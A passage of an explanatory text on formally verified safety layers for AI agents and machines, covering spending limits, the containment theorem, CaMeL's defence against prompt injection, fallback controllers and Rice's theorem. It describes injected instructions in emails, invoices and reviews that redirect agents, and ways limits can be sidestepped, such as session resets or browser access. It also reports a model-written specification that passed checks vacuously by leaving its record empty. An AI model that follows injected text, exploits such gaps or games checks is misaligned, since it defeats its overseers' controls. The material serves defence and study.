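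### Can a machine be proved harmless?

Some researchers think that proofs can prevent physical and social harm as well as software faults. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, imagine terrorists who use an advanced AI system to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and release it from drones. Under their proposal, DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety, and the processors that run AI would accept only certified programs.

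Tegmark and Omohundro's mechanism is a "provable contract", which extends the idea of a smart contract to physical machines. Secure hardware inside the machine checks a formal rule before every action and blocks the action if the check fails. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says he means "provable" in the strong sense that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. He and Omohundro argue that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

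Andrew Dickson objected that nobody has a model of the world adequate for such proofs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of a related approach, quotes his example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified some properties of the landing software, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely. Proving that a DNA machine is safe would be far harder. Dickson argued that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

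He also asked how a buyer could know that the physical machine matched the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects.

Omohundro replied that a government body or a committee of experts could review sequences and digitally sign the safe ones, so the machine wouldn't have to decide whether a sequence is harmful. It would make only sequences with a valid signature. To prevent tampering, the hardware would erase its secret keys if somebody opened it. He considered it reckless that anyone could buy a synthesis machine for a few thousand dollars with no controls on what it makes.

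The signature rule passes the test at the start of this section. The machine can read the sequence and the signature, a valid signature is precisely defined, and checking one takes a fraction of a second. But the proof would show only that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence. The committee must still judge whether a sequence is harmless, and it has no proof either. An intruder could also obtain valid signatures by deceiving the committee or breaking into its computers, as thieves have done at cryptocurrency exchanges. The guarantee also assumes that the machine's tamper protection works, which engineers would have to test on the physical hardware.

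Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. Tegmark and Omohundro promised that AI would synthesise only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and Dickson's objection to that claim is sound. In his reply, Omohundro defends a narrower claim about signatures, and Dickson's argument about simulating bodies does not apply to it. The narrower guarantee would still be valuable, because it would stop anyone from using the machine without review.

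*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model of the world can be useful without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that could really happen, even if it also allows for things that could not. Suppose an engineer doesn't know exactly how a patient responds to insulin, but knows that one unit lowers blood sugar by between 1 and 4 mmol/L. If the patient's level is 10 and must not fall below 4, a dose of 1.5 units is safe across the whole range. However, a patient who responds weakly falls only to 8.5 and remains undertreated, and the proof doesn't cover patients who respond more strongly than the range allows.

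The same article applies this idea to viruses. Instead of simulating a whole body, scientists could model whether any of a virus's proteins would let it enter a human cell, and forbid the virus unless they could rule that out. This would also forbid some useful gene therapies, and the article acknowledges that the modeling is beyond current abilities. Such modeling is a much smaller problem than the one Dickson described, but it covers only infection, and he pointed out that a DNA sequence could do harm in other ways.

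Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that such proposals only move the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time listing possible harms and examining each one. Defenders of the proposals answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. The 737 MAX supports both points, since writing down the assumption about its sensor might have prompted questions but could not have kept the sensor working.

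Later events have supported part of what each side said. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and the proofs about Signal and the xv6 kernel show how much AI has improved at this. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but expected modelling the world and writing specifications to remain harder. The 2026 projects proved properties of programs running on modelled processors, and none required a model of a human body or a society.

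Proponents and critics of Guaranteed Safe AI largely agree that harmful advice is hard to rule out with a formal specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends its approach for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Tegmark and Omohundro propose countering large numbers of persuasive bots by requiring proof that an account belongs to a human. Software could check such a credential, but its holder could still post whatever a language model had written.

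## Using verified software to restrict a learned model

A company that lets a language model pay its bills can put conventional software between the model and the bank, and prove that this software never pays an unapproved recipient or exceeds a limit. The proof assumes nothing about what the model requests, so it holds even if the model makes mistakes or follows an attacker's instructions. The company still can't prove that the model will choose the right bills to pay.

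### A payment agent with a daily limit

Suppose a small company gives its payment agent two rules. It may pay only the accounts on a list, and it may pay at most $500 a day. The model never contacts the bank. It can only send the enforcement layer a request with an account number and an amount, and only the layer has the bank password. The layer's state has three parts:

- L, the list of permitted accounts, which only a manager can change
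- H, a history of the payments the layer has approved in the last 24 hours
- T, the total of the payments in H

When the model outputs a request to pay x dollars to account p, the layer checks that p is in L and that 0 < x ≤ 500 − T. If both are true, the layer adds the payment to H and x to T, then sends the order to the bank. Otherwise it does nothing.

| Time | Request | T before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
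| Monday 9:00 | $300 to the stationery supplier | 0 | Paid, T becomes 300 |
| Monday 9:05 | $250 to the stationery supplier | 300 | Refused, over the limit |
| Monday 9:06 | $50 to an unlisted account | 300 | Refused, not in L |
| Monday 9:10 | −$200 to the stationery supplier | 300 | Refused, not positive |
| Monday 9:20 | $200 to the electricity company | 300 | Paid, T becomes 500 |
| Tuesday 9:01 | $300 to the landlord | 200 | Paid, T becomes 500 |

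Without the check for positive amounts, the request for −$200 would have lowered T to 100. The agent could then have spent another $400 that morning, for a total of $700.

The invariant also has three parts:

1. H contains every order the layer has sent to the bank in the last 24 hours.
2. Every payment in H is to an account that was in L when the layer approved it.
3. T is the total of H and is at most 500.

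The proof follows the same steps as the one for the insulin pump. Because every amount in H is positive, T falls only when a payment becomes 24 hours old and leaves H.

The layer has to record a payment before sending it. If it crashes between the two steps, H contains a payment that the bank never received, and the agent loses part of its allowance for a day. If the layer sent the payment first, a crash could leave H without a record of money already spent.

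Counting only completed payments would be unsafe even without a crash. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 limit. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. The payment layer avoids the problem as long as it finishes checking and recording one request before it checks the next.

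The proof covers the orders sent to the bank, but the bank may delay carrying them out. If the bank carries out Monday's $500 of orders that evening and Tuesday's $500 as soon as they arrive, $1,000 can leave the account within 24 hours.

### The containment theorem

Moon and Varshney proved a general theorem about layers like this one. At each step, the model chooses an action a in state s, the layer produces an effect e in the outside world, and the state becomes s′. If the layer refuses the action, e is "no effect". A policy, written Π(s, a, e, s′), is either true or false of each step. For the payment agent, Π is true if e is "no effect", or if e is an order to pay x dollars to account p, with p in L, x positive and T + x at most 500, where T is the total before the step.

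The theorem uses refinement, the method behind the seL4 proof. It involves a simple abstract model of the layer, M, with policy Π_M, and a detailed model of the implementation, I, with policy Π_I. It makes two assumptions:

1. M satisfies Π_M at every step, for every possible sequence of actions.
2. I refines M. The two start in corresponding states, and whenever I takes a step, M can take a matching step with the same action. If M's step satisfies Π_M, the matching step of I satisfies Π_I.

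The conclusion is that for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … and every run of I with those actions,

Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) is true for every i ≥ 0.

The second assumption implies that every run of I, no matter which model chose the actions, has a matching run of M with the same actions. The first assumption implies that every step of that matching run satisfies Π_M, so every step of the original run satisfies Π_I.

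In the theorem, the learned model is only a source of actions, and it can be any rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far. The rule can make random choices, because the theorem already covers every sequence of actions that could result. Moon and Varshney represent the model in Dafny as a procedure with no body, so the verifier must allow for every value it could return. The only restriction is that each action must be typed, meaning it has one of the forms the interface defines. For example, a payment request must consist of an account number and an amount.

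The theorem is easy to prove, and most of the work is in showing that a particular program meets its two assumptions. PocketFlow, the framework that Moon and Varshney verified, has four kinds of action. The policy lets an agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only listed tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each final proof in at most 2.5 seconds.

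Automatic checks on the specifications missed one serious gap. Moon and Varshney's second test agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template for its specification included a record of tool calls and no record of documents. In one version, the language model left the record of tool calls permanently empty. The statement that every recorded tool call was on the approved list was then true, so the specification passed, although it did not restrict which documents the agent read. A payment layer that never wrote anything in H would satisfy parts 2 and 3 of its invariant in the same way.

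### Every effect has to pass through the layer

The theorem covers the effects that the layer produces. To extend it to everything the agent does, Moon and Varshney assume that every external effect available to the agent passes through the layer and appears in the model as some e. They call this effect exclusivity. If the payment agent can also use a browser where a manager is logged in to the bank, the theorem is still true, but the $500 limit doesn't apply to payments made through the browser.

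The company therefore has to keep the bank password away from the agent and close the agent's other outside connections. It usually relies on the operating system to do this, and the proof does not cover the operating system. Moon and Varshney recommend using both a verified layer and a sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and connections.

A programming language can also remove some of the other routes. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a tool for running scripts in a language with no built-in access to the computer. A script can read a log or restart a service only through operations that the tool provides, and the tool checks each one against a policy. An agent that can run arbitrary commands is generally much harder to restrict, because it can achieve the same effect in many ways.

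Moon and Varshney's model of PocketFlow leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults. A payment layer with a similar proof could therefore still exceed its limit if the running program handled several requests at once.

### CaMeL and its cost in unfinished tasks

A spending limit does not ensure that the agent pays the bill its user had in mind. An attacker may try to change the agent's plan through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, prevents such text from choosing the agent's actions. It builds on a design with two language models, which Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, explain. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from the stationery supplier:

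1. A planning model, which sees the user's request but no emails, writes a short program. The program finds the invoice, extracts the amount and pays the stationery supplier.
2. Conventional software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
3. A second model reads the invoice and returns the amount. It has no access to tools.
4. Before the payment, the software checks the values and their sources against a policy.

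If the invoice contains an instruction to pay someone else, the second model may follow it, but it can only return a wrong amount, because the program has already fixed the payee. A policy could also require a person to confirm any amount that came from an email.

The planning model has to write its program without access to the emails' contents, which makes many ordinary tasks difficult. It also needs a description, in advance, of how each tool arranges its output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, reports that people had to add these descriptions by hand before the agents could complete a reasonable share of tasks. This has to happen only once for each set of tools.

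Researchers usually measure the drawbacks of these restrictions on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and messaging tasks, some with injected attacks. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL with four recent models on 21 tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run on the full set of 97 ordinary tasks and also gives results for a rival system of the same name. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies in the FORGE enforcement system.

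| System | Tasks | Completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 21 Slack tasks | 13–17, depending on the model |
| CaMeL, policies on | 21 Slack tasks | 4–6, depending on the model |
| CaMeL | 97 tasks | 29 |
| SecureClaw | 97 tasks | 59 |
| FORGE, strict information-flow policy | Slack, travel and office tasks | 33.2% |
| FORGE, data-origin policy | Slack, travel and office tasks | 62.5% |

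None of the 629 attacks in the full run succeeded against CaMeL. Developers of competing systems produced both sets of CaMeL results and had to adapt the software to run the tests, so the exact figures may understate its performance. But the drop in completed tasks is large in both sets, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports the same pattern. In that study, turning on CaMeL's policies reduced successful attacks in one category from 138 of 141 to zero, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

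The results for FORGE suggest that much of the loss in completed tasks comes from the chosen policy, since the model and the enforcement software were the same in both rows. The strict policy tracks how trustworthy and how confidential information is as it passes through the agent, while the other policy is based on where data came from. By AgentDojo's count, which includes some attempts that FORGE stopped, attacks succeeded about 0.6% of the time under the strict policy and 0.9% under the other. The strict policy therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half, with little or no measured gain in security.

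Zhou and colleagues keep more of an agent's flexibility by using a programming language's type checker, which confirms before a program runs that each operation receives the right kind of data. In their main example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may include only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The agent can write any program, but the operation that adds an entry to the file accepts only a special type of value that only the DBLP download function can create. A program that tries to add a made-up entry fails the check and never runs. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the agent can look at some results and then write another program under the same restrictions.

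Their system, ELBA, completed about twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies on. In the ordinary security test, all four models resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies off, so the test could not show whether the policies helped. Zhou and colleagues then changed ELBA so that any model that read an attack received the attacker's text as its instructions. This comes close to the theorem's assumption that the model may do anything. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of 735 attacks succeeded against any model, but the agents completed only 40% to 48% of their tasks under attack, compared with 67% to 76% without policies.

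### Amazon's agent policies

Amazon sells an enforcement layer as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. The layer became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway stands between the agent and its tools and refuses every request that no policy permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that developers should treat the language model as untrusted and keep the checks outside both the agent and its tools. It accepts that people should approve critical actions, but warns that people who have to approve everything stop paying attention.

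In one of their examples, an agent may issue refunds below $500, and only within 90 days of the order. Cedar, Amazon's basic policy language, evaluates each request separately, so this rule would allow ten refunds of $499. Limiting the total amount refunded requires a record of earlier requests. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can use such a record.

*Temporal policies*, AWS's documentation for this feature, describes rules that count events or add up amounts over a period of up to 24 hours, just long enough for the payment agent's limit. However, the count or total restarts with each session, and the software that contacts the gateway decides when a new session begins. An agent that used four sessions in a day could therefore spend $2,000 under a $500 rule. Adding or changing such a rule also ends open sessions and clears their records. AWS discloses these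 limits. A company that needs a true daily limit has to keep the total somewhere that all sessions share, such as the payment service.

These policies also depend on the source of the facts they check. In another AWS example, only customers with platinum status can receive a bulk discount. The status comes from the customer's login credentials, which the model cannot change, but the model supplies the other details of the request. A sample rule from AWS permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent looked up in the past hour. The rule would stop a transfer to an account number the model had invented, but it doesn't establish that the company owes money to the owner of an account the agent did look up.

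A rule that uses history also enlarges the trusted base. InfoQ lists some of what a company must provide if it runs Dogwood itself, including reliable timestamps, proof that each recorded event is genuine, and storage that survives a crash. The automatic mathematical analysis that Amazon offers for Cedar is not available for rules that use history. AWS lets customers test a policy in a mode that logs what it would have decided but blocks nothing.

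Amazon's design gives the model more freedom than CaMeL does, because the model can read an email and then decide what to do next. But the gateway checks the contents of a request without tracking where the model got them. If a false invoice leads the model to pay a listed supplier $180 instead of $80, the payment still satisfies both of the company's rules. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* specifies a similar system whose rules can allow, deny, audit or block an action.

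### Machines that cannot simply stop

Verified software can safely refuse a payment because the money stays in the account. If it refuses a command to a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the car keeps moving and something still has to steer and brake. Machines therefore need a fallback controller for when the software refuses a command.

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines a complex, unverified controller that performs well with a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers can verify. A decision module, also simple enough to verify, monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller when necessary.

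Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. A fast, complicated sorting program may contain bugs, while bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, is slow but easy to prove correct. The system runs the fast program and checks its output. If the output is wrong, the system discards it and runs bubble sort on the original list. For a million numbers, bubble sort could take 500 billion comparisons instead of 20 million, but the result is correct.

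Unlike a wrong list, which the system can discard without harm, a collision can't be undone, so the decision module must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the machine to safety. Engineers have to work out which states allow this, then prove that the simple controller is safe from every one of them and that the module always switches before the machine leaves them. The complex controller can then be anything, including a neural network.

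### Braking on dry and wet roads

Suppose a neural network drives a car, and the fallback controller does nothing except brake in a straight line. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It takes 0.1 seconds to detect the need to brake and apply the brakes, which then slow it by 5 metres per second every second. If v is the speed, t the delay and b the braking rate, the car needs a distance of

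v × t + v²/(2b) = 20 × 0.1 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 2 + 40 = 42 metres.

The decision module lets the network control the car while the obstacle is more than 42 metres away, then switches to the brakes. The invariant is that the car always has enough room to stop. During braking, the distance to the obstacle and the distance the car needs to stop shrink by the same amount, so if the car had enough room when it began braking, it stops before reaching the obstacle.

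The calculation assumes that the car does not speed up during the delay, but the network may still be in control then. A proof that holds for any network output must therefore cover acceleration. If the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, it could reach 20.3 metres per second before the brakes act and need 43.2 metres in total to stop. An engineer who used 42 metres would have assumed that the network would not accelerate the car during that tenth of a second.

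A wet road has a much larger effect. If the brakes work only half as well, the car needs

20 × 0.1 + 20²/(2 × 2.5) = 2 + 80 = 82 metres.

The guarantee based on 42 metres then no longer holds, because the engineers assumed a dry road in their proof. A car that switches at 42 metres hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, or 51 km/h, even though the decision module and the brakes behave as the engineers proved they would.

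Engineers could use 82 metres in all weather, but on dry roads the car would then brake at almost twice the necessary distance. They could measure the road's grip and adjust the distance, which would make the grip sensor part of the trusted base. They could also limit the car's speed in the rain to 14.2 metres per second, at which 42 metres is enough on the wet road.

### Fallback controllers in aircraft and cars

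The clearest practical success is a system that overrides human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which US Air Force F-16s have carried since 2014. Its software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to come too close to the ground, the software flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

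In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The system pulled it up and the pilot survived. The rescue shows that a simple fallback can work when the main controller, in this case the pilot, has failed completely. By the early 2020s the Air Force had credited the system with saving more than ten pilots, but that count doesn't measure how often it failed to help or acted without need.

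The system waits until almost the last moment because F-16 pilots often fly low on purpose and would probably switch off software that kept interrupting them. A fallback controller for a neural network involves the same compromise. If it acts early, it leaves more room for errors in the terrain map or the braking rate, but it also takes over in many situations that the network would have handled well.

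Aviation engineers call the wider family of such designs runtime assurance, and ASTM International published a standard for its use in unmanned aircraft in 2017. In 2023, the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA let learned controllers fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The X-62A's software could disconnect a learned controller that exceeded set limits, and safety pilots on board could take over. DARPA reported that the pilots did not have to do so during the dogfights. A few flights can't show that the failure rate is low, but these safeguards let the Air Force test learned controllers in a real aircraft before it had that evidence.

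Developers of self-driving cars often divide the work in a similar way. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025) analysed 641 papers published since 2020 for *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*. They report that developers testing on real roads mostly use learned planners for higher-level choices, such as which manoeuvre to make, and keep conventional software below them as a safeguard. For example, a learned planner may propose a lane change, and conventional software calculates a path that stays within the car's physical limits and avoids the space that other objects occupy. If no such path exists, the car doesn't change lanes.

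Like the automatic brakes in the previous section, this safeguard works only if a perception system, usually another learned model, reports every object in time. Hu and colleagues also note that fixed rules can't cover every traffic situation, which is a main reason for using learned planners.

### Harmful text and permitted actions

An enforcement layer can check who receives a message, but it can't prove that the message is harmless. For this reason, Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their guarantee. Their policies concern the type of an action, its details and the state of the system, and a true message can have the same type and recipient as a false one.

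*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) includes a mild example from AgentDojo. A user asked an agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had added a recommendation for a different hotel to that hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, including the recommendation. The test counted this as a successful attack. The enforcement software had worked as intended, because the policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user, which any useful travel assistant must be able to do.

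AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes checks that Amazon added to its gateway in June 2026 to detect harmful content and exposed personal information. The gateway can reliably act on the result of such a check. But the task of judging whether a text is harmful has no formal definition, so the check has an error rate, and the guarantee can't be stronger than the check.

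A permitted action can also serve a harmful purpose. The payment agent could send $500 a day to a listered supplier for goods that never arrive. Every payment would satisfy the policy, and the company would lose $15,000 in 30 days. The limit still matters, because without it the agent could have emptied the account on the first day. Similarly, the car's fallback controller can prevent a collision with an obstacle while the network still drives the passenger to the wrong town.

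Sometimes the user's own request gives an attacker this opportunity. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a document, and the attacker adds an instruction to make a payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that this case and the hotel reviews were CaMeL's only two failures in its original evaluation, and that other systems have trouble with the same cases. The paper treats both cases as a limit of all defences that track where information comes from. Such a defence can establish that the payment instruction came from the document, but the user had asked the agent to follow the document's instructions.

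Blocking also can't make an agent act. If the payment agent never pays the electricity bill, it breaks neither of its rules. According to InfoQ, Amazon plans to let Dogwood express requirements that something must eventually happen. Software could then detect that the bill was still unpaid two days before it was due, and either alert a manager or pay it through a fixed routine that doesn't involve the model.

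## Meeting a safety requirement by limiting what a system can do

An enforcement layer lets a model request anything and then refuses some of the requests. Engineers can also build a system that lacks the means to cause the failure in the first place. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The requirement forbids a set of outcomes.
2. The system has no means of producing any of them.
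3. Therefore the system meets the requirement, whatever its aims or errors.

An insulin pump with a reservoir of only 0.1 millilitres would hold at most 10 units of standard insulin, which contains 100 units per millilitre. Until somebody refilled it, the pump couldn't deliver more than that, even if its software were full of bugs or an attacker controlled it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute the premises. The first premise doesn't cover requirements that something must happen. A tiny reservoir doesn't ensure that the patient gets insulin, and a pump that never doses would also respect the limit. The first premise also doesn't cover "do no harm" unless someone can specify which outcomes count as harm.

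The second premise can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. Some patients who need large doses use insulin with 500 units per millilitre, so 0.1 millilitres contains 50 units. A wearer who refills the reservoir straight away can receive 20 units of standard insulin within an hour. The pump could also display a false reading that leads the wearer to inject more insulin with a syringe. The pump would then have delivered no more than 10 units, but the patient would have received more, so whether the requirement is met depends on whether it limits what the pump delivers or the total the patient receives.

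A limit holds regardless of a system's aims or errors only if the system can't change it. A pump's software can't change the size of its plastic reservoir, but a software fault might overwrite a maximum dose stored in the pump's settings.

The limit also makes the pump less convenient. Real pumps often hold 200 or 300 units, while a person who uses 50 units a day would have to refill the tiny reservoir five times a day.

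### Leaving an operation out of a language

The same argument applies to programming languages. A C program can compute any memory address and write to it. Ordinary Java code has no operation for this and can reach an item in an array only by its position. Java first checks that the position exists, and stops with an error if it doesn't. Ordinary Java code therefore can't write past the end of an array, however careless or hostile the programmer is, and nobody has to prove this separately for each program. This guarantee depends on Java being implemented correctly, and on programmers not using the features that let Java call C code.

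Lean and Rocq use a similar restriction to ensure that functions finish. They normally reject a function that calls itself unless each call works on something smaller, such as a shorter list. Without this rule, a function that never finished could serve as a "proof" of a false statement.

Restricting a programming language can sometimes prevent violations of a safety requirement without ruling out anything else. Suppose a program must never open a certain safe. A program that meets this requirement never reaches its instruction for opening the safe, so a programmer could delete the instruction without changing what the program does. Programs written in a language without the instruction can therefore do everything that programs meeting the requirement can do in a language with it.

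Most operations are harder to remove. A payment program has to be able to pay, and whether a payment is allowed may depend on what the program did earlier. No software can work out, for every program that programmers might write, whether it obeys such a rule.

### Rice's theorem

The reason goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 and concerns a simpler question, whether a program will ever stop. Suppose a program D could always determine this correctly. A programmer could then write a program G that reads the text of any program p and uses D to find out whether p would stop when given its own text as input. G runs forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no.

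When G is given its own text, it runs forever if D answers that it will stop, and it stops if D answers that it will run forever. D is wrong either way, so D can't exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies the halting problem to safety. It considers a program that runs another program, e, and opens a safe if e stops. The combined program meets the safety requirement exactly when e runs forever. Software that always recognised safe programs could therefore be used to find out whether e stops, which no software can do for every e.

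Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs do, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof uses a program that runs forever without doing anything visible. Suppose this silent program has the property and another program, q, lacks it. A third program silently runs e and, if e stops, behaves like q. This third program has the property exactly when e never stops, so software that recognised the property would solve Turing's problem. If the silent program lacks the property, the same argument works with a q that has it.

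The theorem concerns behaviour, not text. Software can easily determine whether a program contains the instruction for opening the safe.

### Why every rulebook leaves out a safe program

Pérez-Acle asks what a gatekeeper with unlimited time could achieve if it had to support each approval with a certificate that a machine can check in a finite number of steps. A rulebook here is a fixed procedure for checking certificates, and it is sound if it never certifies an unsafe program.

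Every violation has a certificate, namely the number of steps after which the program opens the safe. Anyone can run the program for that long and watch. Safe programs are different, because no sound rulebook can certify all of them. Given any sound rulebook, a programmer can write a program that does the following:

1. It searches through all possible certificates for one that certifies this very program as safe.
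2. If it finds one, it opens the safe.

If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe, so the rulebook would be unsound. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the search never succeeds and the program never opens the safe. The program is safe, but the rulebook does not certify it. Adding a special rule for it creates a new rulebook, which fails to certify another safe program.

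The omitted program doesn't have to be much longer than the rulebook. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four simple rulebooks, and each program was about 940 characters longer than the rulebook's code. No rulebook can certify even all the violations of two other requirements: that a program never reveals a secret, and that it eventually answers every request.

A time limit makes the question answerable. If a program may run for only a million steps, a gatekeeper can run it for a million steps in a sandbox and check what it does. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a program could then run the gatekeeper on itself within the limit and do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts.

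Despite these results, people can still prove that a particular program is safe, as the seL4 proof shows. The results also have little bearing on typical programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps exposed every known violation. The difficult programs are those designed to defeat the gatekeeper, or those whose safety depends on a hard mathematical question. For example, a short program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it found one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote.

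*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) shows that a fixed verifier can't prove both that a record of behaviour complies and that the record's complexity is above a certain level. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that produces the record. The paper concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above that level, but the theorem doesn't support this, because the obstacle is proving that the complexity is high. For example, a list of a million random doses has high complexity, yet a computer can quickly check that none is above 10 units.

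### Accepting only programs that come with a proof

The standard reply to Rice's theorem is that a gatekeeper can accept only programs that come with a proof of safety and reject the rest without determining whether they are safe. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea as proof-carrying code. The programmer does the hard work of finding a proof, and the receiving computer only has to check it.

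Such a gatekeeper rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows that this is acceptable if its list includes every program it must admit and no unsafe ones. The share of safe programs that a crude list rejects depends on the programs. In an exhaustive test of tiny machines, a list that admitted only those without the forbidden operation included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. All the rejected safe machines contained the operation but could never reach it, so deleting it would have put them on the list.

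This shifts work to programmers, who can often rewrite a safe program that fails the check so that it passes. The three languages below make the check easy by limiting what programmers can write.

### Bitcoin Script

Bitcoin attaches a short program to each amount of money, stating what somebody must supply to spend it, usually a valid signature. The language for these programs, Script, has no loops or backward jumps, so each instruction runs at most once and a longer running time requires a longer program. Every node can therefore check every payment without risking an endless calculation.

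A program without loops can still use too much memory. Bitcoin's Script language originally had one instruction that copied a value and another that joined two values. Using both doubled a value's length, so repeating the pair 40 times would turn one byte into about a terabyte with only 80 instructions. Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, disabled the joining instruction and several others in 2010, and Bitcoin also limits each value to 520 bytes.

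A serious failure in August 2010 happened outside Script, so no restriction on Script could have prevented it. Somebody created about 184 billion bitcoins, although Bitcoin's rules allow no more than 21 million. The code that compared the money entering and leaving a transaction added two very large amounts, and the total wrapped around, as in the insulin pump's 8-bit check. Developers released a correction within hours, and the network abandoned the blocks that contained the false coins.

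Script is too simple for programmers to write something like Balancer's exchange in it. Ethereum's designers instead allowed loops and made each transaction stop when it reaches its fee limit.

### eBPF and its checker

Linux can load small programs into its kernel, for instance to filter network traffic or measure performance. These eBPF programs run with the kernel's privileges, so a faulty one could crash or take over the machine. Before one runs, a Linux component called the verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the range of values each variable could have.

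Suppose a program uses a byte from a network message to choose an item from a list of 16. The byte can be anything from 0 to 255, so the verifier rejects the program. If the programmer adds a test that continues only when the byte is below 16, the verifier narrows the range to 0 to 15 and accepts the program. The verifier originally rejected all loops. Since 2019 it has accepted loops it can follow to the end, within a total limit of a million instructions. It still rejects some safe programs because its ranges are too loose, and programmers have to rewrite those programs.

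The verifier itself has had serious bugs:

- In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul used a mistake in its ranges for 32-bit values to gain full control of an Ubuntu machine at the hacking contest Pwn2Own.
- In 2021 Paul succeeded at the same contest with another mistake, in how the verifier tracked 32-bit logical operations.
- In 2023 a testing tool from Google revealed that the verifier sometimes skipped a path because it wrongly treated it as equivalent to one it had already checked.

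In each case, Linux could accept a program that read or wrote memory it should not have reached. The verifier is harder to trust than a proof assistant's small checker because it has to find the reasons a program is safe as well as check them, which takes roughly 20,000 lines of C. Linux developers responded partly with another restriction, and most systems now let only privileged users load eBPF programs by default. Researchers have also begun to prove parts of the verifier correct. *Verifying the Verifier* (Vishwanathan et al., 2023) found errors in the range calculations of older Linux versions and proved that the calculations in version 5.19 were sound.

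### Cedar

Amazon kept its policy language Cedar simple so that software can analyse how a policy handles every request it might receive. A Cedar policy has no loops and can't define its own functions, so every decision finishes quickly. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes how software translates policies into logical formulas that a solver can analyse. The translation is exact, so the solver finds a difference between two policies if and only if there is one.

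For example, a company might change its rule from "refunds below $500" to "refunds of at most $500". The software can report that the two rules differ only for a refund of exactly $500. If the company instead rearranges its policies without meaning to change what they allow, the software can prove that they still allow the same requests. Rice's theorem rules out a tool that can do this for every pair of programs in a general-purpose language.

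The price of this simplicity is that Cedar by itself can't express a daily spending limit like the payment agent's.

### What an AI system may do and what it is able to do

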